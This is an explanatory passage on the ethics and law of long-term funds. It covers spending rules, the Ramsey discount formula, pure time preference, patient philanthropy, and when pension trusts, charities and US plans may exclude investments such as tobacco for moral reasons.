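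Market returns do not stay at a steady 3%, so many funds smooth their spending. Hansmann describes Yale's rule at the time, which set each year's spending at 70% of the previous year's plus 30% of 4.5% of the endowment's current value. If a university had been spending $45 million a year from a $1,000 million endowment that then fell to $700 million, the rule would reduce spending to $41 million, a 9% cut after a 30% loss. Current students would keep most of their teaching, but the university would be spending 5.9% of what remains, and if prices do not recover, less will be left for later students.

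Hansmann doubts that fairness supports preserving an endowment. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, so a university that saves is taking from poorer students to give to richer ones. On grounds of equality, it should borrow instead and let later students repay the debt through higher fees. The argument for saving is that endowments had earned about 4% a year while incomes grew by 2%, so each dollar withheld from a student today buys considerably more for a later one. Hansmann calls this an argument from efficiency, which must outweigh the unfairness.

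The objection has less force against a fund built on oil. Today's Norwegians did not make the oil, and whatever they pump and spend is gone. In a passage about exhaustible resources in *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) wrote that a government is "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". If a government turns oil into shares and spends only the return, later citizens get something in place of what their grandparents used up, even if those later citizens are richer for other reasons.

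### The Ramsey formula

To weigh a larger gain for richer people against a smaller one for poorer people, economists use a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit's present value falls with each year of delay. Greaves defines the other terms in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate.

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare only because it comes later.
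- η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. In the usual model it is the same number as γ, the relative risk aversion that helped to choose Ruth's portfolio.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Investing for future people does more good than spending now if the return is higher than r. With Hansmann's figures and δ at zero, a university that earns 4% while incomes grow by 2% should save if η is 1, because the required return is only 2%. If η is 2, the required return is 4%, so saving and spending do equal good. If η is 3, the required return rises to 6% and the university should spend.

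Greaves describes a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson that helps people find their own η. Money is transferred from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, but some of it is lost on the way. Accepting a loss of up to 60% implies an η of 1, and accepting up to 84% implies an η of 2. Few people have a firm opinion about where their limit lies between those figures.

Over long periods, small differences in the discount rate have large effects. £1,000,000 due in 100 years is worth about £370,000 today at 1%, £52,000 at 3% and £7,600 at 5%. Greaves traces almost all of the disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus about how much to spend on slowing climate change to their discount rates, which were 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

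Greaves explains that trustees can use the market return to compare investments, but not to decide whether to invest in the first place. If a toll road would earn 4% and equally safe bonds 5%, the fund should prefer the bonds. Whether it should invest the money or pay it to today's pensioners still depends on δ, η and g, though many trustees would rather use the market return and avoid the philosophical questions.

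### From a discount rate to a spending rate

We can use the same formula to test Tobin's principle. Suppose a fund lasts for ever, earns a certain 3% a year and provides its beneficiaries' entire income, so their consumption grows at the same rate as the fund's payments. Moving a pound from one year to another brings no gain when the return equals δ + ηg, so the best growth rate for payments is (3% − δ)/η. The fund must grow at that rate to sustain them, and it can spend the rest of its 3% return.

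| η | δ | Yearly growth of payments | Share of the fund spent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | −1% | 4% |

Tobin's trustees are supposed to have no time preference, yet on these assumptions level payments are best only if δ equals the fund's return, or if η is infinite, which means caring only about the worst-off generation. When η is 1 and δ is zero, the fund never pays anyone, because it can always do more good by waiting another year. Hansmann used a different model and also found that level payments are best only in very special cases.

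Real beneficiaries have other income, and if their wages are rising, the fund has a reason to pay out sooner than the table suggests. Treating all generations' welfare equally therefore does not require level spending. Level spending is still a defensible compromise, because it is easy to check and stops each board from favouring the people it knows.

### Growth, risk and lateness

A single discount rate combines largely unrelated reasons for discounting. Discounting for growth, the ηg term in the Ramsey formula, depends on later people being richer. If they are poorer, g is negative and the same reasoning gives their money more weight than money today.

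Discounting for risk allows for the chance that a benefit never arrives. If a fund has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century, so a payment due then is worth 37% of a certain one. This discount reflects the chance of payment, not how much the recipients matter. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* accordingly treats pure time preference as only one part of the rate at which government appraisals discount welfare.

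Uncertainty about the rate is harder to handle. Suppose trustees think 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right. Greaves describes the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal to average the present values, which for the £1,000,000 gives about £189,000, as if the rate were 1.7%. Another economist, Christian Gollier, pointed out that averaging future values instead gives a result closer to the higher rate. A pound invested today would grow to £67 on average, as if the rate were 4.3%. Neither average is fundamental, and Greaves argues for going back to the expected welfare of the people affected.

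Tarsney concludes in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations they are meant to represent. Trustees of a long-term fund also have a practical reason to record each component of the discount rate separately. If growth stops in 2050, they can then remove the component for growth, whereas trustees who recorded only "3%" may not remember what that figure included.

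### Does lateness alone matter?

A positive δ in the Ramsey formula discounts future benefits and harms only because they come later. Ramsey himself called this ethically indefensible. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It is hard to see why the injury would matter less because of its date. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the British government set δ at 0.5%, which gives the child's injury 61% of the weight of the same injury today.

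Greaves adds further arguments against a positive δ. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next and would be slightly better off in the next. Under a positive δ, her living later can count as the worse outcome, although it is better for her and affects nobody else. If a later date always reduces value, even for past events, a death in 1826 was worse than a death today. If only future events are discounted, people can foresee regretting their own choices. On Tuesday, someone who discounts the next day by 60% will choose one doughnut that day over two on Wednesday, knowing that by Wednesday he will wish he had chosen two.

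The main argument on the other side appeals to agent-relative concern, the extra weight people may give to those close to them. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that morality lets parents favour their children over strangers, and that present people may likewise favour themselves and their near descendants. Greaves reports a reply by Parfit and others that permission to favour one's family does not make a stranger's welfare less valuable. The permission limits what morality can demand, but it is no reason to treat the welfare of everyone born later as less valuable.

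Arrow also calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would oblige people to save more than two thirds of their income for successors who would be richer anyway. The fund that never pays out is an extreme case of the same problem. This is a serious objection to setting δ at zero and then maximising, but a positive δ is a strange remedy. If the problem is that the sacrifice benefits richer people, raising η addresses it directly. If nobody should have to give up two thirds of their income for anyone, trustees can set a minimum payment to present members without changing δ.

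Some argue for a positive δ because, without one, total welfare over an endless future may have no finite value, in which case a planner cannot rank options by their totals. But as Greaves notes, an extremely small δ would solve that problem.

*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends the unusual view that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save. Even if Lloyd is right about private citizens, trustees have less room for partiality. Arrow's parent spends their own money on their own child, whereas a trustee holds other people's money and must be impartial, which rules out favouring the members they happen to know. The pensioner's forty years of contributions give her a special claim, but it would be just as strong if she were due to collect her pension in 2070.

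### Where each number sits in the software

Suppose Millbrook's manager builds a system that decides how much to pay out each year as well as what to hold. Its objective might be to maximise the sum, over every future year t, of

pₜ × Nₜ × u(cₜ) / (1 + δ)ᵗ

where pₜ is the probability that the fund still exists in year t, Nₜ is the number of beneficiaries, cₜ is what each has to live on from all sources, and u is the curve that turns money into welfare.

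| Number | Where it sits | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, g | Inside the forecast of cₜ | The manager's economists, with an outside check |
| Risk of loss | pₜ | Actuaries, with an outside check |
| η | The shape of u | The trustees, after consulting members |
| δ | The divisor | Whoever wrote the fund's purpose, or the trustees within it |

Growth does not need its own term because the forecast already includes it. If an engineer uses a 3% discount rate from a government manual as δ, the pure time-preference rate, the system may count growth twice. Discounting by an unnecessary 2% a year reduces the weight given to people 50 years from now to 37% of what it would otherwise be.

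The survey *Discounting Disentangled* asked experts separately about pure time preference (δ), η, growth and the risk-free interest rate, and called the first two "central normative parameters". Economists know more than trustees about growth, but they have no special authority on how much a nurse's welfare in 2090 should count. Taking the median of their answers, as Britain did for δ, therefore amounts to polling a small and unusual group on a moral question. For a sovereign wealth fund, the number should be set by a legislature that has to defend it in public. Voters may be impatient too, which is a reason to make the number hard to change in an election year.

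Software may also contain a discount rate that nobody chose for moral reasons. Engineers who train a system by reward usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor, often 0.99 per step, because it makes training more stable. If a step is three months, the discount rate is about 4% a year. If a step is one trading day, a reward a year away counts for 8% as much as one today, which is an annual discount rate of more than 1,100%. This may do little harm when the system only trades shares within limits that the trustees have set. But a system that also decides payouts, or how much to invest in forests and toll roads, would give almost no weight to the retirement of nearly every current member.

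Trustees can look for a discount rate in the system's decisions without reading its code. They can offer it a simulated choice between paying members £1 million now and paying them a larger sum in 20 years, and raise the larger sum until it changes its answer. If it switches at £1.8 million, it is discounting money at about 3% a year, and somebody should be able to explain why it uses that rate.

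### Can a fund wrong people who owe it their existence?

Large economic choices change who is born. If a sovereign wealth fund spends 4% a year instead of 3%, the state hires more teachers, people take different jobs and meet different partners, and couples who would have met anyway conceive at different moments. Eventually nobody alive would have existed under the 3% rule. Suppose Ingrid, born in 2090, inherits a much smaller fund because of the 4% rule but has a life worth living. The fund has not made her worse off, because she would not have existed under the 3% rule. If an act can wrong only people whom it leaves worse off, the fund has not wronged her or anyone else in her generation. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

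Parfit responded that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives. This principle explains what is wrong with spending too much, and it fits the objective above, which adds up welfare regardless of whose it is. It does not cover choices that change how many people live. Greaves notes that the standard discounting framework assumes a fixed population, so a system that could raise its score by increasing Nₜ would need a theory of population, which no trustee has.

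Ingrid may also have a complaint of her own, because people can be wronged without being made worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Fiduciary law works the same way. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a solicitor had to give up his profit even though the trust had also gained. If trustees undertook to hold a fund for whoever is a citizen in 2090 and then raided it, they broke a duty to Ingrid, even if she is glad to be alive.

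That reply works only if a duty already exists. If a parliament openly adopts a 4% rule before anyone has promised more, the trustees who follow it break no promise, and Ingrid has to argue that the rule itself was unjust. The non-identity problem is therefore hardest to answer for the people who write a mandate. It hardly arises for most pension decisions, because everyone who will turn 65 before 2091 has already been born.

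### Patient philanthropy

If δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero but most people act as if it were higher, a patient fund has an opportunity to do more good by waiting. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that many donors should invest their money for decades or centuries before giving it away. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies how such a donor should time spending when other funders are less patient.

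Trammell explained the central argument to Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) in the podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*. Interest rates include a reward for waiting, because most people prefer benefits sooner. If investments earn 6% a year while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 4%, the difference of about 2% reflects other people's impatience. A more patient donor can earn that difference every year, and after a century the donation does 6.7 times as much good. The same effect appears in land prices. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning a property outright, so a buyer can get the rights to the property after the first century for about a tenth of the full price.

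Waiting also lets donors use later knowledge. A donor in 1820, for example, could not have known to fund bed nets to prevent malaria. Since the best moment to act is unlikely to be this year, Trammell thinks donors should usually save money for a better one.

In the boldest example, which assumes that global poverty disappears, Trammell calculated that investing money for 279 years and then giving it to ordinary investors in rich countries would create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. At 2% annual growth, those investors would be 250 times richer than their counterparts today, but a fund earning 4.4% a year would be 165,000 times larger.

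The result depends heavily on η, so anyone unsure about η has reason to doubt plans that last for centuries. At η = 1, a dollar does 1/250 as much for the future investor as for today's, and the fund is still ahead by a factor of 660. Waiting is then better if today's investor is less than 660 times as rich as the poorest. At η = 2, the fund is ahead by a factor of only 2.6, and it would take more than 3,700 years to overcome a 660-fold gap in wealth.

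Expropriation is a more practical worry, since a war, a revolution or a tax can take the money. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* accounts for a 1% yearly risk of loss by lowering the return from 5.2% to 4.2%. The fund still grows 61-fold over a century, instead of 159-fold. But the risk may grow with the fund, as Trammell accepts, because a large unspent fund attracts people who want the money. The assumed return is doubtful too. American shares have averaged more than 7% a year over a century, but investors in Russia and Germany lost nearly everything at some point, and a forecast based on the markets that survived will be too high.

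Governments also limit accumulation by law. Hansmann notes that American private foundations must spend at least 5% of their investment assets every year. At a 7% return, a foundation that spends only this minimum grows about fivefold in a century, compared with 868-fold if it spends nothing. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, applies a model of patient and impatient funders to these rules. In the simplest version, patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient funders spend nothing later, so a minimum payout makes patient funders give up much of what they hoped to gain. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, worries more that foundations are too cautious, since they hold about $1 trillion and spend little of it while urgent needs go unmet.

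Value drift means that later trustees may serve aims other than the founder's, including their own. Trammell suggests designing institutions that resist it, for example by making it easier to sue a fund that abandons its purpose. But preventing drift can be just as bad if the founder's aims were wrong. A fund that can amend its purpose can correct those aims, but it is also more exposed to drift.

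The most troubling objection is that people need help now. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, compares two ways of using $10 billion. Giving it now to charities that save a life for $5,500 would save about 1,818,000 people. Investing it at 7% for a century would turn it into $8.68 trillion. But if poor countries become as rich by then as the United States is today, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, and the money would save only 1,157,000 people.

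The calculation is right, but it depends on stopping after exactly 100 years. Once poor countries have caught up, the cost of saving a life should rise more slowly. If it rises by 2% a year and the fund still earns 7%, waiting another ten years puts the patient donor ahead. Trammell replied to Bouchard that the argument for patience never required waiting exactly 100 years. This reply defends the theory, but a plan whose result reverses between year 100 and year 110 is a poor basis for leaving people to die now.

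Bouchard also argues that poor people would rather have the money today than have a foundation invest it for them. Trammell answers that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than those people want. This is paternalism towards living people for the benefit of others, and a child who dies of malaria in 2027 will have no descendants to share in the gain.

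Donors may choose whom to help and when, but Millbrook's trustees have already promised to pay the 85-year-old this month. A higher expected total in 2300 would not excuse a missed payment.

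## When a fund may put moral commitments above returns

The Millbrook Fund's mandate bans investment in tobacco companies without giving a reason, but whether the ban is lawful depends on the reason. The ground is financial if the trustees expect lawsuits and falling sales to make tobacco a bad investment. It is shared if it rests on the beliefs of the members, many of whom have nursed people with lung cancer and may not want to profit from cigarettes. It is independent if the trustees think it is wrong to profit from a product that kills its customers, whatever the members believe.

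The ground for the ban also determines when a manager should stop applying it. If the ground is financial, the ban should lapse once tobacco shares are cheap enough to make up for the lawsuits, and an automated manager could judge that as part of its ordinary forecasts. If the ground is shared or independent, the price is irrelevant, and a system that bought the shares because they were cheap would break the fund's promise.

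The same misconduct can provide any of these grounds. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's national fund, sold its shares in a steel producer in 2018 after finding signs of systematic safety and environmental failures. One incident had injured dozens of workers. The managers sold because they expected the failures to cost the company money, and by 2025 the decision had earned 115 million kroner more than holding the shares would have, relative to the market. Another investor could have sold the shares out of concern for the workers.

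### The argument that loyalty forbids it

Many American lawyers believe that only the financial ground is compatible with the duty of loyalty. Their argument has three premises.

1. Loyalty requires trustees to invest solely in the beneficiaries' interest.
2. In a fund that exists to pay pensions, the only interest that counts is financial.
3. Trustees who adopt a limit on a shared or independent ground are pursuing something other than that interest.
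4. Therefore such trustees are disloyal, even if the limit costs the fund nothing.

The legal scholars Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff gave the best-known version in 2020. They sorted ESG investing, which takes account of companies' environmental, social and governance records, by the trustee's motive. A trustee with a risk-return motive uses the records to earn more for the risk taken, while one with a collateral-benefit motive wants to help somebody else, such as workers or the climate. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that the sole-interest rule allows ESG investing only when the trustee reasonably expects a better return and acts for that reason alone. Under that test the Norwegian steel sale would be allowed, but a sale made for the workers' sake would not, even if it earned the same 115 million kroner.

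The word "solely" in the first premise is open to challenge. John Langbein, another trust scholar, argued in 2005 that courts should ask whether a transaction was in the beneficiaries' best interest, and let a trustee with a conflict prove that it was. On that test a tobacco ban that cost nothing would survive, whatever the trustees' motive. A ban that took 1% off everyone's pension would not, unless the members' interest includes something besides money. Langbein's reform therefore rescues only cheap exclusions. (He was mainly concerned with conflicts such as a bank that acts as trustee and deposits the trust's money with itself, and had been a critic of social investing since 1980.)

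There is also a good reason to keep the strict rule. Trustees who already want to sell the fund's tobacco shares will easily believe a forecast that the shares will do badly, and nobody else can tell whether they wanted to sell before they believed the forecast.

The third premise looks weaker when we consider a single beneficiary. Suppose Ruth boycotts a farm and asks a friend to do her shopping. If the friend buys that farm's eggs because they are cheaper, she saves Ruth 50p but isn't being loyal to her. Acting for someone can include respecting her refusal to profit from something. In a pooled fund, however, a board that honours Ruth's boycott also imposes it on a colleague who would rather have the money. The case for acting on a shared moral commitment therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that members share it.

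None of this supports the independent ground. Its defenders are right that loyalty never licenses wrongdoing, and that no trustee has to rob a bank because the beneficiaries would gain. But owning shares in a tobacco company is lawful, and people disagree about whether it is wrong. A trustee whose conscience forbids it can resign. It is much harder to see why her conscience entitles her to accept lower returns on other people's pensions.

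### What English law permits

The leading English case on the second premise, *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, concerned the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme, which had some trustees from the National Coal Board and some from the miners' union. According to Pensions World (2016), the union wanted the scheme to support British coal by avoiding overseas investment and industries that competed with coal. The judge rejected this policy in April 1984, holding that trustees must serve the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, which are normally their best financial interests. According to a summary of the case, he also found that the union's trustees were trying to carry out union policy, whatever they said about the beneficiaries' good.

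The word "normally" allows exceptions. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, accepted that if all the beneficiaries were adults who condemned alcohol and tobacco, larger returns from those industries might not be for their "benefit". He expected such cases to be rare. Under *Cowan*, then, the second premise is a presumption that trustees can sometimes rebut. The case offers little guidance on concerns that members really hold, because the policy in dispute was the union's.

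The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gave trustees a more usable permission in 2014. Its guidance, reprinted in the Law Commission's *Background Material on the Law of Pension Investment* (2016), says that trustees may always consider financial factors and should consider those that are material. Avoiding tobacco because of litigation risk is financial. Avoiding it "because it is wrong to be associated with a product which kills people" is not. Trustees may act on a non-financial factor if they pass two tests:

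- they have good reason to think that members share the concern;
- the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund.

Under the guidance, trustees do not always have to survey members. Britain has ratified the treaty against cluster bombs, so trustees may assume that most people object to them, especially if some members have written in to agree and none to disagree. It may be enough that a majority of members opposes an investment and the rest are neutral. But if the issue is controversial and a minority strongly disagrees, courts would expect trustees to consider only financial factors.

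At Millbrook, a tobacco ban would probably pass if 70% of members wanted it and few of the others minded. A ban on arms makers might fail even with 55% in favour, if another 30% firmly believed that those companies keep the country safe.

To apply the financial test, suppose tobacco makes up 1% of the share market and returns two percentage points a year more than the rest. Excluding it from Millbrook's £6.8 billion in shares would cost about £1.4 million a year, or 0.014% of the whole fund, which is hard to call significant. The guidance cites *Harries v Church Commissioners*, a case from the early 1990s in which the Church of England's investment body thought it acceptable to exclude 13% of the market but not 37%. The court found no legal error in that view.

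Trustees should apply the financial test to all the bans together, because a board that considered each one separately could approve ten without finding a significant cost. Ten bans like the tobacco one would reduce the return on the shares by 0.2 percentage points a year. Over forty years, money that would otherwise have grown at 5% a year would end up about 7% smaller.

This is a respectable version of the slippery-slope argument. In Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026), an American law firm's newsletter, Lund gives the stronger version, that the only way to avoid disaster is to prohibit every factor except the provision of retirement benefits. But a limit on the total cost would also prevent the disaster. And a complete prohibition would not keep moral views out of trustees' decisions, since trustees could describe their moral objections as long-term risks.

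The weak point of the British approach is the distinction between financial and non-financial factors. The actuaries' professional body and a group of investment consultants, IFoA and ICSWG, told the Law Commission that the two-stage test does not seem workable and that trustees are confused about climate risk. A coal company's emissions may look like a purely moral concern over one year, but they could affect the returns on everything a member owns over the forty years until she retires. The test also gives no figure for a "significant" loss. Still, the guidance lets trustees weigh the evidence on both stages together, so very strong feeling among members can justify a small risk of loss, and weak agreement can be enough when advisers expect no loss.

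A fund may accept significant financial detriment for moral reasons if the trust deed expressly permits it, or if members with their own pots have chosen that particular fund. Trustees may also have more flexibility in a scheme whose members share a religion or a political cause. The Law Commission's *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries* records that the government accepted most of the Commission's recommendations in October 2014.

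### When the purpose itself is moral

The second premise does not fit a charity, whose purpose may have nothing to do with money. In 2022, two charitable trusts asked the High Court to confirm that they could exclude investments inconsistent with the Paris climate agreement, even though doing so might reduce their returns. Somers-Joce and Koch (2022), in *Butler-Sloss v The Charity Commission*, explain that the court reasoned that trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes. If a charity exists to protect the environment, an investment that damages the environment works against that purpose, even though its returns help fund the charity's work.

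The Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* reprints the ten points in which the judge, Mr Justice Green, summarised the law. Charities normally further their purposes by getting the best return for an appropriate risk. But if trustees reasonably think an investment may conflict with those purposes, they can exclude it after weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict against those of the financial loss. They may also consider the risk of losing donors. Trustees who do this properly have met their duty, even if a court would have decided differently.

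Scholars and the regulator disagreed about how much the case changed. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a commentary, finds that trustees now have broader discretion than lawyers had understood, whereas the Charity Commission insisted that the legal principles were the same as before. Both may be right, since discretion is of little practical use to trustees who are afraid to exercise it. In 2020 the regulator had heard complaints that its existing guidance did not give some trustees enough confidence to invest responsibly.

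In the judgment, Green warned charity trustees to be careful about making decisions on "purely moral grounds", because supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree. The two trusts won because of the purposes set out in their founding documents. An independent ground therefore becomes lawful when someone with the authority to set a fund's purpose has written it into that purpose. A donor can do that for a charity, and a parliament can do it for a sovereign wealth fund. Millbrook's board has no such authority unless the trust deed provides it.

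### American company plans: *Spence* and the 2026 proposal

American law comes closest to accepting the whole argument. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act requires fiduciaries of company plans to act "solely in the interest" of members and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. In 2014 the Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits and said that a plan's documents cannot override the Act. An American employer therefore can't write a moral purpose into its pension plan as a donor can into a gift.

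According to Martin, Amert and colleagues (2026), only one court has ruled in detail on how these duties apply to ESG investing, in *Spence v. American Airlines*. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline, mostly over how its investment manager, BlackRock, used the plan's shares to vote and put pressure on companies. The plan had not refused to buy anything. In January 2025 a Texas judge found that the airline had been disloyal but that it had not been imprudent, because other plans did the same. He called the finding on prudence a "shocking result", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*.

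In its final September judgment in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas awarded no damages because Spence had not shown that the plan lost money. The court instead issued a permanent injunction. The airline may not allow votes or shareholder proposals on the plan's behalf for non-financial ends, must appoint two independent members to its benefits committee, and must certify every year that its managers pursue only financial performance. In February 2026 the judge refused to reconsider, clarified how the airline could comply, and awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million. Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* (2025) concludes that critics of ESG can change company policy through the courts without winning damages.

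Finding a fiduciary disloyal without a loss is orthodox law, because the no-conflict rule has never required one. The court in *Spence* found serious conflicts. BlackRock was one of the airline's largest shareholders, and the airline failed to keep its own climate goals separate from the plan. Those facts would have been a problem for any fiduciary, whether or not ESG was involved. They also limit what can be concluded from *Spence* about moral commitments, because the case was about the wishes of the company and the manager. The court did not decide whether a plan could honour an objection that its members had voted for.

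The Labor Department wants to settle that by regulation. On November 23, 2026, it proposed a rule that is open for comment for 60 days (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). The current rule, from 2022, lets a fiduciary choose an ESG fund for its wider benefits if it is financially indistinguishable from the alternative. It also lets employers consider workers' wishes when they decide which funds to offer, as long as the funds meet financial criteria. The proposal would end both permissions and apply the same standard to voting. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, overstates the proposal by describing it as a ban on considering ESG factors. On Almazora's account, a plan could still offer an ESG fund if it could show that risk and return alone justified the choice, though officials expect that to happen "very rarely".

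The tiebreaker is a good test of the sole-interest rule because it allows moral choices only where they appear to cost members nothing. It seems perverse that, under the proposal, a fiduciary choosing between two truly equal funds could lawfully pick one at random but could not pick the one that members would be happier to own. The department's best answer is that ties are easy to find. If one fund's expected return is 5.0%, another's is 4.8%, and each estimate could easily be wrong by a percentage point, the two funds are financially indistinguishable, and so are many others. If the small differences are real, a fiduciary who may break every such tie on moral grounds will earn less on average.

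The answer affects little money for now. About 5% of 401(k) plans, in which each worker has a separate account, offered an ESG (environmental, social and governance) fund in 2025, and those funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to restrict ESG investing in company plans. A law would be harder to reverse than a regulation, which matters because the Department of Labor changed its position in 2020 and again in 2022.

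| Reason for leaving out tobacco | British pension trust | English charity | American company plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a bad investment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The members or supporters object to it | Allowed without a risk of significant detriment | May count, for example if donors would leave | Employers may weigh workers' wishes in choosing the funds on offer; the 2026 proposal would end this |
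| It is wrong, whatever they think | Only if the trust deed permits it | Allowed if it conflicts with the charity's purposes | Not allowed |

### Do members share the concern?

Where the law lets members' views count, trustees have to find out what those views are. Opinion polls are a poor guide because people can tell a pollster they care about the planet without giving anything up. The economists Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets described a better method in 2021. A Dutch pension fund for retail workers let members vote on whether it should do more to press companies on some of the United Nations' development goals, and promised to act on the result. About two thirds voted in favour. Support was strong even among members who expected it to reduce their returns, and it persisted after the fund put the policy into practice.

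The vote is good evidence that ordinary savers, not just wealthy donors, may accept some financial sacrifice for a moral aim. It is weaker evidence that they would support any particular ban. Members voted on talking to companies, which is cheaper and less divisive than refusing to own them, and someone can favour clean water without wanting the fund to sell its shares in an oil company. Members who voted may also have cared more about these issues than those who ignored the invitation.

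Millbrook could reduce that last problem by surveying fewer members and trying harder to reach them. If 2,000 of 50,000 members answer an email and 68% want a ban, the trustees still don't know what the other 48,000 think. A random sample of 400, phoned repeatedly until nearly all have answered, would have a margin of error of about five points. The trustees should ask how much pension members would give up and how strongly opponents of the ban feel, since under the Law Commission's guidance a determined minority can matter more than the size of the majority.

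### What Norway's exclusions cost

Norway's fund has the longest detailed public record of what moral exclusions cost. Its product-based exclusions cover companies that make or sell products such as certain weapons, tobacco and, above set thresholds, coal. Its conduct-based exclusions cover companies that pose an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious wrongs, such as grave human rights abuses, severe environmental damage or gross corruption. An independent Council on Ethics recommended most exclusions and the central bank's board made the final decisions, until the government suspended new exclusions in November 2025.

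Norges Bank Investment Management reports that the fund's equity benchmark has returned 2.42 percentage points less since 2006 than it would have without ethical exclusions.

| Exclusions | Effect on total return since 2006 | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Product-based | −3.51 points | −0.04 points |
| Conduct-based | +1.10 points | +0.01 points |
| All | −2.42 points | −0.03 points |

The yearly figures are easier to interpret than the totals, because the totals are percentages of the money invested in 2006, which has since multiplied. If Ruth invested a lump sum that would grow to £400,000 over forty years at 7% a year, losing 0.03 percentage points of return each year would leave her with about £395,500. Many nurses would give up £4,500 to avoid investing in tobacco and cluster bombs, though some would not.

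Excluding weapons makers accounts for most of the cost of product-based exclusions, and excluding tobacco companies accounts for some of the rest. Among conduct-based exclusions, leaving out companies that had done severe environmental damage helped returns most. These results might suggest that excluding companies for their conduct raises returns, while excluding whole industries lowers them. A plausible explanation is that a company that poisons a river may also be badly run, while a cigarette maker can be very well run.

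But this is only one stretch of history, and the measured cost is small compared with the variation chance could produce. Suppose the difference between the benchmark's annual return and the full market's has a standard deviation of 0.3 points because of the exclusions. After twenty years, the standard error of the average annual difference is 0.3/√20, or about 0.07 points, which is more than twice the measured cost. The record is therefore consistent with a true cost of 0.15 points a year or with a small gain. The weapons result depends on wars and defence budgets that nobody could have forecast in 2006.

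Norway excluded a limited number of companies from a portfolio of thousands, so its record is weak evidence about a fund that excludes a third of the market, or one that owns only British shares and would lose a much larger part of its choice. The figures also compare indexes, which leaves out the cost of employing people to investigate companies. The record does show that moral exclusions need not be ruinous for a large, diversified fund with a short exclusion list.

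Since 2012, the fund's managers have decided on 633 sales for financial reasons, often over matters that sound ethical, such as human rights or deforestation, and have reversed 39. Together, these sales have added 0.68 points to the return on shares, or about 0.01 a year, although they reduced it by 0.04 points in 2025. The yearly gain is nearly the same as from the conduct-based exclusions. But the managers would have had to stop the sales if they had lost money for twenty years, while a moral exclusion may serve its purpose even if it loses money.

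### Complicity, influence and condemnation

That job depends on why the fund objects. Suppose Millbrook owns £3 million of shares in a clothing company whose suppliers use forced labour, and its members strongly disapprove.

They may want to avoid complicity, which means sharing responsibility for somebody else's wrong. The committee that designed Norway's guidelines in 2003 held that owning shares in a company likely to commit gross wrongs can make the fund complicit in them. The usual objection is that Millbrook bought its shares from another investor, so the company never received the money, and selling them would free no one. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues, however, that people who knowingly take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if their own part made no difference, as with one bomber crew among hundreds in a raid on a city. A shareholder's part is much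 smaller than a crew member's, but shareholders do take part, because they receive the profits and elect the directors.

On this view Millbrook should sell, even though the labourers gain nothing. It should be strictest about buying newly issued shares and bonds, because that money does reach the company. It need not tell anyone about the sale, and it can buy again once the abuse has stopped.

Members who mainly want to help the labourers should be more reluctant to sell. Exclusion could affect the company by making capital more expensive, since the remaining investors must hold more of its shares and will want a higher return for the extra risk. In a simple model where investors otherwise agree about risk and return, the extra yearly return they demand is

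λ × s² × w × f / (1 − f)

where λ is their dislike of risk, as in the robo-adviser's formula, s is the part of the excluded shares' volatility that other shares cannot offset, w is those shares' fraction of the whole market, and f is the fraction of all investors' money that joins the boycott. Take an industry that makes up 1% of the market, with s at 15% and λ at 3. If a fifth of all money boycotts it, its cost of capital rises by 0.017 percentage points. Even with four fifths it rises by only 0.27 points. Norway's fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, would add a thousandth of a point by itself. Few companies would close a factory over that.

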